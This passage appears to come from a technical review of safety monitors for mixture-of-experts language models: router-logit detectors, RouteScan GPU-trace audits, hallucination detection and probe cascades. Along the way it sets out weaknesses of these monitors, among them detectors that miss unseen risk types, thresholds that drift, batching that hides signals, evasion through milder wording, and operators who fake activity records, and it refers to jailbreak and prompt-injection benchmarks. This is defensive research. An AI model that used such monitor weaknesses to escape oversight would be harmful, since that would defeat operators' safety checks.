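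The only outside evidence on false alarms comes from MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with images. Accuracy fell from 43% to 41.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 43% to 37% for Kimi-VL. If the detector blocked questions regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly, it blocked about 3% and 14% of these harmless questions. These rates are close to the false-refusal rates on HoliSafe, although random variation between runs could explain part of either loss.

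### Which router scores the detector needs

Yang and colleagues retrained the Qwen3-VL detector on a limited number of experts per layer to test whether a few experts carry most of the information. They chose either the experts with the largest weights in the full detector or random ones. The last two columns show attack success rates, and the rows for random experts are averages over five draws.

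| Experts per layer | Choice | False refusals | Unsafe combination | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Largest weights | 8.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Random | 10.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| 64 | Largest weights | 5.5% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| 64 | Random | 6.2% | 2.0% | 14.4% |
| 128 (all) | – | 5.5% | 2.0% | 14.5% |

For detecting harmful requests, eight random experts per layer worked nearly as well as eight selected ones, and with 64 the difference almost disappeared. Many different groups of experts therefore contain enough information for detection. In the silencing experiments, by contrast, the choice of experts often mattered a great deal.

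The choice of layers mattered mainly for false refusals. A detector that used only the early layers refused 14.5% of safe requests, compared with 9.5% for the middle layers and 5.5% for the late ones. The late layers alone did about as well as all layers together.

Yang and colleagues also compared the detector's weights with the scores they had used to choose experts for steering, and found almost no correlation in either model. They suggest this helps explain why steering worked poorly, because the information useful for detection is spread over many experts.

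A simpler reason to expect a mismatch is that the steering scores compare unsafe requests that the model refused with unsafe requests that it answered, while the detector compares unsafe requests with safe ones. The scores therefore relate to refusal and the detector to harmfulness, which earlier work on hidden states found that models represent separately. Large weights are also a poor guide to importance when many inputs carry the same information, because training can divide the weight among them in many ways.

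### Risk types missing from the training data

In another test, Yang and colleagues left one unsafe category at a time out of the detector's training data. When they left out unsafe images, attacks of that type succeeded 83.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL, almost as often as with no detector (84.5%). Leaving out unsafe combinations raised the success rate for that category from 2% to 32%. The detector still detected the other two categories, in which the text itself is unsafe, fairly well without matching examples.

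The detector therefore seems to learn several patterns rather than one general sign of harm. Unsafe wording in one category probably resembles unsafe wording in another, while a harmless question about a violent picture has little in common with either. This makes the perfect scores on MISHard and MM-SafetyBench less surprising. The MISHard sample, for example, consisted of unsafe combinations, a category the detector had seen in training.

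An operator can easily add examples of a known attack and retrain the detector, but a low error rate on known types of attack is weak evidence that the detector will recognise a new one.

### Why small differences in routing are enough

The detector's success is compatible with the earlier evidence from Zhang and colleagues and from Siddiky that harmful intent barely changes which experts a model uses. Those studies mostly measured how much routing changes overall, and a detector can use a very small change if it is consistent.

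The example from the first section shows how this can happen. A token with the hidden state (1, 2) gave the four experts logits of 1, −1, 2 and 0, so the router chose experts 3 and 1. Suppose that harmful intent shifts the hidden state slightly, to (1.2, 2.1). The logits become 1.2, −0.9, 2.1 and 0.3. The router still chooses experts 3 and 1, with weights of 0.711 and 0.289 instead of 0.731 and 0.269, so a count of expert use would not change. But a detector can use the rise in expert 4's logit from 0 to 0.3, even though the layer never uses that expert.

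In a real model, differences in topic and wording would usually hide a shift of this size in any single logit, but combining many logits makes it easier to detect. Suppose that harmful requests raise each of 400 logits by a tenth of its standard deviation. One logit would give an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the other variation in the logits were independent, their average would give an AUROC of about 0.92. Real logits are correlated, so each extra one adds less, but the same reasoning explains why a few hundred randomly chosen logits can work almost as well as selected ones.

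The logits can carry this information because each router is a linear map of the hidden state h, z = Wh. If a detector gives the logits of one layer the weights a, its score is

a · z = a · (Wh) = (Wᵀa) · h

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A linear detector on router logits is therefore also a linear probe on the hidden state that enters the router, but it can use only some directions. In each layer of Qwen3-VL, it can use at most 128 of the 2,048 independent directions. This is still true if the logits are standardised, since standardising only shifts and rescales them.

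Other studies confirm that routing reflects much of what is in the hidden state. *RouterInterp* (2026) used sparse features of the hidden state to predict which experts a router would select, and was more accurate than predictions from word statistics. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a linear classifier identified the type of task from routing alone with 92.5% accuracy. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports that a decoder trained to reconstruct text from the experts selected for each token recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. An operator who stores routing records should therefore protect them as carefully as the text itself.

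If routing reveals a request's words and subject, as these findings suggest, the harmful-request detector could be relying on those rather than on intent. HoliSafe does not pair each unsafe request with a safe one on the same subject, and the detector's failure on unseen categories suggests that subject and wording affect its predictions. A simple classifier trained only on the words of the question would be a useful control, and it might do nearly as well as the detector on the categories with unsafe text.

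### Comparison with hidden-state probes

Router logits contain only part of the information in the hidden state, so a probe on the hidden state should do at least as well if it has enough training data and uses the same layers. Probes of this kind are an established method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which such probes detected high-stakes conversations and deception, often sooner and with less compute than classifiers that process the text. A detector based on routing therefore needs some advantage over hidden-state probes to be worth using.

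Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state of Qwen3-VL's final layer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and an overall error of 5.3%, compared with an error of 4.4% for the router logits. Almost all of the gap came from false refusals, which were 9.5% for the hidden state and 5.5% for the router logits. If each category had 200 test requests, the difference in false refusals is eight requests.

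The comparison also favours the router detector because it combines router scores from all 48 layers, while the hidden-state probe uses only the last layer. That layer prepares the choice of the next word, so it may not be the best one for detecting harmful requests. A probe on one hidden state would need only 2,049 parameters, a third as many as the router detector, which Yang and colleagues describe as compact.

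Two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles, compare the methods on other tasks. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, trained detectors to recognise questions about an object missing from the picture, such as what colour the dog is when there is no dog. They used pairs of images, one with the object and one with it edited out, and recorded the router's probabilities at the word for the object. In Qwen3-VL, detectors using these probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.9988, and those using the final hidden state reached 0.9980.

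Both images in a pair come with the same question. A probe on the word's initial representation, before the model had combined it with the image, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The routing therefore carried information from the image, not from the question's wording. It is less clear that this information was about the missing object, because every image without the object had been edited and the routing probe may have picked up traces of the editing.

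Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, provide the most careful comparison, on text alone. They had a language model label each of 78,955 short segments of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning with one of six roles, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work, then trained linear probes to predict the role from a single token. They scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six roles. A role's F1 score combines the share of its predicted cases that are correct with the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Always predicting the most common role would give a macro-F1 of 0.096.

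The best single router layer scored 0.608 and the best single hidden state 0.658. Nine router layers together scored 0.659. As a control, Wang and colleagues compressed the hidden states from the same nine layers to the same number of values as the router logits. The compressed states scored 0.657.

| Study | What the probe detects | Router | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Unsafe requests (overall error, lower is better) | 4.4%, all layers | 5.3%, last layer |
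| Guo and colleagues | Missing objects (AUROC) | 0.9988, all layers | 0.9980, last layer |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning role (macro-F1) | 0.608, one layer | 0.658, one layer |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning role (macro-F1) | 0.659, nine layers | 0.657, nine layers, compressed |

These results fit the linear-projection argument. When each probe reads one layer, the hidden-state probe does better because the hidden state contains more information. With several layers, the router probe recovers most of the information it was missing. Router logits therefore seem to summarise the hidden state well, but none of the comparisons shows that they contain safety information a hidden-state probe could not find.

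Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probe was only picking up wording. When they classified whole segments with some surrounding context, router scores reached 0.709, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.566. A single language model assigned the labels, which were not checked against human judgement, but a similar control would help with harmful requests.

Routing is a practical signal for detection mostly because it is convenient. An operator whose software already records router scores could add a detector with little effort. Routing may also be observable where hidden states are not. Lv and colleagues, for example, detect malicious text prompts from GPU activity rather than from router logits.

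### Detecting hallucinations during generation

All the harm detectors so far work before the model answers. A monitor could also follow routing token by token while the model writes. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) tested this for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Its method, InnerExpert, assumes that a model may lack knowledge when its router does not score any experts clearly above the others, or when the chosen experts produce conflicting outputs.

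For each token the model writes, InnerExpert calculates six kinds of signal in every MoE layer:

- the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is high when the router has no clear preference
- the share of the routing weight that each expert has received so far in the answer
- the Gini impurity of those shares, 1 − Σuᵢ², where uᵢ is the share of expert i
- the effective number of experts, 1 / Σuᵢ²
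- the similarity between the outputs of the chosen experts
- a measure of how varied each chosen expert's outputs have been

If four experts have equal shares, Σuᵢ² is 0.25, so the Gini impurity is 0.75 and the effective number is 4. Within a layer, each of these two measures can be calculated from the other. InnerExpert adds two signals that are available in any transformer, one from its hidden states and one from its attention. A small classifier combines the measures and signals into a score for each token, and the highest token score becomes the score for the answer.

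To train the classifier, Fonseca and colleagues had OLMoE and Gemma-4-26B-A4B answer news questions from 2024 and 2025, once with a supporting passage and once without. Another language model marked the false parts of each answer, and its labels for whole answers matched a human annotator's in 173 of 200 cases. The researchers tested the classifier on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other question sets.

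The table shows the average AUROC over the five test sets. HaluNet, which Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, is a trained detector that uses hidden states and output probabilities but no routing. Semantic Energy compares several sampled answers to the same question.

| Method | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert (decision trees) | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
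| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 | – | – |
| Semantic Energy | 0.866 | 0.475 | – | – |
| Hidden-state signal alone | 0.817 | 0.722 | 0.605 | 0.551 |
| Entropy of expert use alone | 0.613 | 0.884 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Router entropy alone | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |

InnerExpert had the highest average in both models, but it beat HaluNet by only 0.03 in OLMoE and 0.01 in Gemma. Single routing signals were unreliable. The entropy of expert use worked very well for whole answers in Gemma but poorly in OLMoE. In Gemma, router entropy tended to be lower during false answers, which contradicts the simple idea that high router entropy indicates missing knowledge.

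The paper does not show how much the routing signals add to InnerExpert. The full classifier always combines them with hidden-state and attention signals, and the paper tests routing signals on their own only one at a time. The single signals also had no trained classifier to combine their values across layers, so some of InnerExpert's lead over them comes from training. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once on only the routing signals and once on only the hidden-state and attention signals.

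The way Fonseca and colleagues collected the answers creates a more serious problem, because InnerExpert could score well just by detecting whether the prompt included a supporting passage. In the training data, Gemma's answers contained a hallucination 85.4% of the time without a passage and 13.3% of the time with one. For OLMoE the rates were 99.7% and 66.2%. On these answers, a detector that only recognised whether there was a passage would have an AUROC of about 0.86 for Gemma and 0.80 for OLMoE. The passage changes the text that the model attends to, so it could easily affect both the attention and the routing signals. The test results may have the same weakness, since the paper's counts show both kinds of answer in all five test sets. Separate results for answers with and without a passage would show how well InnerExpert detects hallucinations themselves.

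InnerExpert also needs much more computation than the harmful-request detector. OLMoE took 1.15 seconds to generate 100 tokens normally, 1.26 seconds with HaluNet and 3.5 seconds with InnerExpert. Gemma's time rose from 3.8 to 9.4 seconds with InnerExpert. The method has to save the outputs of individual experts and repeatedly calculate statistics over all the text generated so far. A detector that used only router scores would avoid much of this work, but Fonseca and colleagues did not time one.

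### Thresholds on unfamiliar inputs

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but an operator also has to choose a threshold, and a good threshold for one dataset can be a bad one for another. Guo and colleagues set their threshold on one collection of images and then used it on a second. Among images that contained the object, the Qwen3-VL detector raised false alarms on 2 of 120 (under 2%) in the first collection and 79 of 115 (69%) in the second. For Gemma, the number of false alarms rose from 2 to 36. Ranking was also worse on the second collection, but with an AUROC of about 0.8 for both models, the detectors could still usefully distinguish images with the object from those without it.

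InnerExpert had a similar problem. On Gemma's answers, the decision-tree version had an F1 score of 0.80 on the news questions and between 0.41 and 0.64 on the other four sets, even though its AUROC stayed above 0.84 on all five.

Hidden-state detectors can also flag more harmless prompts than intended. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several on four dense chat models, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. At those thresholds, a linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Another detector, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of known harmful and harmless examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

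Router logits are a projection of the same hidden states, so there is no reason to expect their thresholds to be more stable. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 using HoliSafe requests. The false-refusal rates of 5.5% and 12% therefore apply to requests like those in HoliSafe, and the rate on ordinary conversations could be several times higher. An operator can change the threshold without retraining, but needs a sample of harmless requests from the service's own users to choose a suitable value.

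## Auditing through hardware traces of expert use

The detectors in the previous section need router scores or hidden states from inside the model's software. A provider may refuse to share these with an outside auditor because both can reveal what users wrote. Lv and colleagues designed RouteScan for this situation. It estimates whether a request is harmful from how much work the graphics processor (GPU) did for each expert, without using the prompt, the reply or the router scores.

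### What the auditor receives

RouteScan assumes that a provider records GPU activity during prefill, adds it up over the whole prompt and passes the totals to a regulator, who checks them afterwards. The regulator also has labelled traces from harmful and harmless prompts run under controlled conditions.

A GPU divides its work into threads, small units that run in parallel. If the software runs each expert separately, an expert that receives more tokens uses more threads. Lv and colleagues checked this on OLMoE by comparing the software's token counts with the GPU's thread counts. Across 4,923 expert runs, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already found a perfect correlation in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

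From the thread counts, the auditor can therefore work out how many of the prompt's tokens each expert processed, but not which tokens those were, how much weight each expert received or how close the other experts came to being chosen. Unlike a detector on router logits, RouteScan can use a shift in the router's scores only if the shift changes which experts the router selects.

### From thread counts to a risk score

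For each layer, RouteScan first divides an expert's count by the layer's total:

pᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

These load shares remove the direct effect of prompt length. RouteScan then adds four summary numbers per layer:

- the active share, which is the fraction of the layer's experts that processed at least one token
- the effective share, which is the effective number of experts, e^H, divided by the number of experts in the layer, where H is the entropy of the load shares
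- the active share minus the effective share
- 1 minus the ratio of the effective share to the active share

Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two per token, and a ten-token prompt gives them loads of 10, 6, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The non-zero shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.168 and e^H = 3.2. Four experts were active, but the load was as concentrated as an even spread over 3.2 experts. The active share is 0.50, the effective share is 0.40, and the last two numbers are 0.10 and 0.20.

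OLMoE has 1,024 experts in 16 layers, so each request becomes a list of 1,024 load shares and 64 summary numbers. The detector processes the list as follows:

1. Score each feature by how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts, and by whether the difference has the same direction in all the training datasets.
2. Keep the highest-scoring features. The number kept is larger when the evidence is spread over many features.
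3. Use logistic regression to learn a weighted sum, s, of the features that remain.
4. Convert the sum into a probability, σ(as + b), with a and b fitted on held-back training data. Flag the request if the probability is at least 0.5.

The classifier is linear, like the router-logit detector. Lv and colleagues chose a simple one to reduce the risk that it would learn patterns specific to the training datasets.

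### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, running each model on an RTX A6000 and an RTX 5880 GPU. They held out one dataset of harmful prompts at a time, trained and calibrated the detector on the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the eight combinations of model and GPU.

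| Held-out dataset | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.9985 | 92.5–98.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8–94.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.6–92.5% |

The ranking was good throughout, so the thread counts contain information that carries over between datasets. Accuracy varied more because the threshold is set on the training data and not adjusted for other datasets. For example, if four harmless prompts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6, and four harmful ones score 0.7 or more, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would still flag two of the harmless prompts.

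With DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000, the detector missed about 17% of harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and flagged about 4% of their harmless counterparts. On HarmBench, it missed no harmful prompts but flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. These rates follow from the reported accuracy and F1 score, because each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one. The AUROC was similar on the two datasets, at 0.976 and 0.987, so a regulator who knew only the AUROC would expect the detector to behave the same way on both.

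### Unseen styles of jailbreak

In a second test, Lv and colleagues trained the detector on plain harmful requests and jailbreaks made with AutoDAN, then tested it on jailbreaks made with two other methods, PAIR and CodeChameleon. They ran this test only on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For the unseen methods, AUROC ranged from 0.954 to 1.000 and accuracy from 84.7% to 99.5%.

Both of the lowest figures come from PAIR jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The same detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on AutoDAN jailbreaks but an accuracy of 92.1%. All of its errors in the AutoDAN test were false alarms, on about one in six of the harmless prompts.

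These results probably overstate how well RouteScan recognises disguised harm. The harmful prompts in this test were wrapped in jailbreaks, while the harmless ones were plain requests. The wrapper itself can change the routing, so the detector could do well by recognising elaborate prompts of any kind. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether it does, but Lv and colleagues did not include any.

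### Phrasing and vocabulary

Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words in each harmful prompt and keeping the rest of the sentence. They kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the detector was not tested on variants of its training prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows why matched phrasing matters. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of dense models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were nearly perfect on similar data. But when the harmful content was replaced and the sentence structure kept, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the now harmless prompts. They had learned the typical phrasing of harmful test questions. The prompts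 in each of RouteScan's training pairs share their phrasing, so its detector can gain little from this shortcut.

However, the most obvious difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in these pairs is vocabulary, so the detector may be reacting to dangerous words rather than intent. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in their own probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of safe XSTest prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate.

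Lv and colleagues do not compare RouteScan with a classifier of that kind or test it on harmless prompts with alarming words. Transfer to a new dataset does not settle the question, because different collections of harmful prompts share much of their vocabulary and the researchers made the harmless versions in the same way each time. RouteScan may still be useful if it mostly detects dangerous words, but then a user could avoid it by choosing milder ones, and it would raise many false alarms about people who discuss dangerous subjects for good reasons.

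### Conditions on a production server

RouteScan needs a separate trace for each request. Lv and colleagues don't give a batch size, but their description suggests they ran prompts one at a time. A busy server normally processes many requests in a batch, so each expert handles tokens from several users at once.

Suppose an expert normally processes 10% of tokens but 30% of the tokens in a particular harmful prompt. A trace of that prompt alone would show the full increase. If the server processes the prompt together with 15 harmless ones of the same length, the expert handles (30 + 15 × 10) / 16, or about 11%, of the batch's tokens, so the increase nearly disappears. Even if the auditor noticed it, the trace would not show which of the 16 users had sent the harmful prompt. *Mirage* (2026) studies a different leak, through the timing of cached text, and also treats a single request at a time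 as the easiest case for someone reading such signals.

Software can separate the requests again. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, has a feature called *routed experts replay*. According to its documentation, the expert choices for a whole batch go into one block of memory, and vLLM then sorts them by request. A provider could add up these records and give an auditor the counts for each prompt. But the counts would come from the provider's software rather than the hardware, and the provider would have to handle the token-level records to produce them.

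The way the software runs the experts may also make auditing harder. RouteScan relies on each expert appearing as separate work on the GPU, but faster programs combine the work of all the chosen experts into a fixed sequence of operations. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) profiled such a version of vLLM and found the same pattern of 216 GPU operations in each of 360 steps. They recorded the model only while it was generating text, so prefill might still reveal more.

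The auditor also has to trust the provider. Lv and colleagues assume a provider who follows the rules but wants to disclose as little as possible. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that a chip's own activity records are read by software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. They instead clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables, which lets an auditor measure activity without the operator's help. Measurements from the probe could be used to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, but this is far coarser than telling one prompt from another. For now, RouteScan is better suited to auditing a cooperative provider than one a regulator suspects of cheating.

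### What the counts reveal about users

RouteScan's main attraction is privacy, so Lv and colleagues also tried to recover private information from its traces. Their prompts were based on synthetic medical notes. In the first test, they used a model to try to reconstruct each prompt from the expert counts. The reconstructions had little word overlap with the originals (a score of 0.16 out of 1) and contained none of the exact names, dates, identification numbers or clinical values. A language model checked 54 of the reconstructions for paraphrased details and found no sensitive facts.

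The second test used simple classifiers to infer general attributes. On kinds of medical scenario missing from the training data, the classifiers could not identify whether a case was severe or recent, but they could partly identify whether it concerned cancer (AUROC 0.746). When the cancer classifier was at least 90% confident, it was right about 52% of the time, against a base rate of 31%. Lv and colleagues call this a weak trace of the user's condition.

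*MoEcho* is much less reassuring about the same kind of data. Ding, also an author of RouteScan, and colleagues considered an attacker on the same machine who measures how many prompt tokens each expert processes. They trained a classifier on 8,000 medical prompts to identify the illness from a list of 116, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The table shows how often the classifier was right when it had the exact counts.

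| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Long, fixed template | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |
| Short, free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long, free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

Measuring the counts through the GPU instead barely changed accuracy. For short template prompts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. TinyMixtral, which has just four experts per layer, leaked much less than the other models. All four models in the RouteScan tests have at least 32 experts per layer, so it is unclear how well the audit would work on a model with a few large experts.

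The two papers use the counts for different tasks. Reconstructing an unknown prompt in full is very hard, whereas identifying a prompt from a known list is much easier, especially when the prompts follow a standard form. An insurer or employer might only need to identify a prompt from a list. Ding and colleagues also found that the more two subjects differ, the more experts have counts that distinguish them. Of the 1,664 routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 353 had clearly different counts for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, compared with 85 for liver cancer and colon cancer.

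Some of this leakage may be unavoidable. RouteScan works because the counts differ between a harmful prompt and a version with a few words replaced. Counts that distinguish those words are likely to distinguish some private words too.

### Why totals leak less than token-level records

Records of the experts chosen for each token reveal far more. A model writes one token at a time, so an observer who can identify the active experts at each step gets a separate record for every token of the reply. Ding and colleagues used such records to reconstruct 93.6% of the tokens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's replies to one set of prompts, and 82.5% when they had to infer the experts from GPU memory timing. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 86% when they trained on one subject and tested on another. With three other copies of the model running, the share of experts they identified correctly through the GPU fell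 from 94% to 68%.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* shows how much the order of the records helps in recovering text. A decoder that used the whole sequence of records from gpt-oss-20b recovered 91.2% of the tokens, while a small network that decoded each token separately recovered only 63.1%. The paper does not measure recovery on passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

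Adding up the records loses the order of the tokens and which experts were used together. For example, if three tokens go to experts {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}, then experts 1 to 4 process 2, 1, 2 and 1 tokens. Three different tokens that go to {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} give the same totals.

Upper limits give a rough idea of how much information is lost when only each expert's total use is recorded. In each layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router picks one of 35,960 sets of four experts, which conveys at most 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, that is 363 bits per token, or about 36,000 bits for a prompt of 100 tokens. The totals for the same prompt are 768 numbers between 0 and 100, one for each expert in each layer, and convey at most about 5,100 bits. Real routing contains much less information in both cases, because the choices in different layers are related. The gap between the two limits widens for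 longer prompts, because the limit for token-level records grows in proportion to prompt length and the limit for totals grows only slowly.

The protection is therefore weakest for short prompts, and a prompt of one token has none. Totals collected for each step of a reply would give no protection either, since each step processes a single token. An auditor who wants to protect users should ask only for totals over whole prompts, as RouteScan does, and accept that these contain nothing about the reply. Adding up the counts over a whole batch would hide individual users better, but it would also hide harmful requests.

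## What a routing monitor would catch in real use

Test sets for harmful-request detectors typically contain a large share of harmful requests, whereas almost every request in ordinary use is harmless. In ordinary use, the detector also has to run without slowing the service.

### What it costs to record routing

Routers already compute their scores, but a server normally discards them once a layer has finished. The closest existing feature is in vLLM, which can return the experts chosen for each token. Its developers built this for reinforcement learning, where the training software has to reproduce the routing. It covers both the prompt and the reply, and in the configuration they tested it reduces output throughput by about 2% and takes about 14 MB of memory per GPU. It returns only the IDs of the chosen experts, not the router logits. An operator could use it to produce expert totals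 like RouteScan's, but would have to modify vLLM to run the router-logit detector from Yang and colleagues.

The feature returns its records only when the reply is complete, so a monitor can use them to review an answer later but not to stop it. The server drops the records it has collected if it pauses a request and resumes it later. It also leaves blanks for text that it processed earlier and cached, which could be most of a long chat.

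Storing every token's expert choices takes a lot of space. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers, and vLLM stores each expert number in two bytes, so each token takes 768 bytes. A million requests of 1,000 tokens each would take 768 GB, nearly 200 times as much as the text itself. Storing only the number of times each request used each expert would take about 12 GB, as would storing only the router logits at the last token of each prompt. An operator who runs the detector inside the server can keep just one score per request, which also avoids storing records that could reveal the text.

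The best measurements of how much live monitoring slows a model come from a probe on hidden states. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe this probe, a small detector that scores every token of the prompt and the reply. Their company, Reflection AI, ran it on its model Beam and held back each output token until its score was ready. With 64 simultaneous users, running the detector on one of the model's four GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU for the detector cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. A router-logit detector reads only one token per request and should cause less delay, but these results show that even a tiny amount of arithmetic can slow responses noticeably.

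### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a detector catches 96% of harmful requests and flags 5.5% of harmless ones, which are about the rates that Yang and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the detector flags 960 of them. It also flags about 55,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

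In general, let π be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the share of correct alarms depends much more on f than on d. Raising d from 96% to 100% would increase that share only from 1.7% to 1.8%. The table keeps d at 96% and varies f.

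| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Kimi-VL) | 119,880 | 0.8% |
| 5.5% (Qwen3-VL) | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |

The reported rates are also for the model and detector combined. Without the detector, Qwen3-VL refused 3% of safe requests and 85% of requests with unsafe text. If all 1,000 harmful requests contained unsafe text, adding the detector would prevent 150 harmful answers but cause about 25,000 extra refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 170 for each harmful answer prevented.

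A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half the alarms right, but showing that a detector achieves it takes a lot of data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number m of independent harmless examples needed to set a threshold:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds α. If both are 5%, the operator needs at least 59 examples. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the minimum to 2,995. With 200 examples, no threshold could guarantee a rate below about 1.5% with the same confidence.

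Even a large sample helps only if it resembles later traffic. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads data containing hidden malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Two other probes had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

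Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who monitors every step of an agent's work therefore has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate over the whole task.

### Probes as the first stage of a cascade

Refusing every flagged request would turn away tens of thousands of harmless users in the example above. A cascade instead sends flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. That classifier would process about 56,000 of the million requests, using less than 6% of the compute needed to check them all.

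Suppose the second classifier recognises 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then refuses 912 harmful requests and about 550 harmless ones, so 62% of its refusals are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because harmless requests that confuse the first classifier are likely to be hard for the second one too. The cascade also can't catch the 40 harmful requests that the first classifier missed.

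Probes suit the first stage because they take so little compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). In January 2026, Anthropic published more detailed results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), and Google DeepMind did so in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

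| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Type of misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyber attacks |
| What the probe reads | Prompt and answer | Prompt only |
| Share sent to the second stage | 5.5% of live traffic | About 8% in tests |
| Second stage | A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | A general model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions |
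| Main evidence | A month of live traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks by human testers | Tests on collected and generated prompts |

Anthropic ran its cascade as a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on the scores. The full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated therefore did not lead to a refusal, which is similar to the share of false alarms in the example. The 0.05% includes correct and mistaken refusals, so the system would have mistakenly refused at most 500 requests per million. It used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous pair of classifiers.

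The second stage in this system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe 55% of the weight, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Combining a routing signal with the classifier might also help, even if the signal were less accurate than the classifier. A routing signal would probably add less to a hidden-state probe, which already draws on the same information.

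Google DeepMind's cascade uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends cases in between to the larger model. In tests, this gave a lower error than either the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The results informed the company's use of probes in live versions of Gemini, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate from that deployment.

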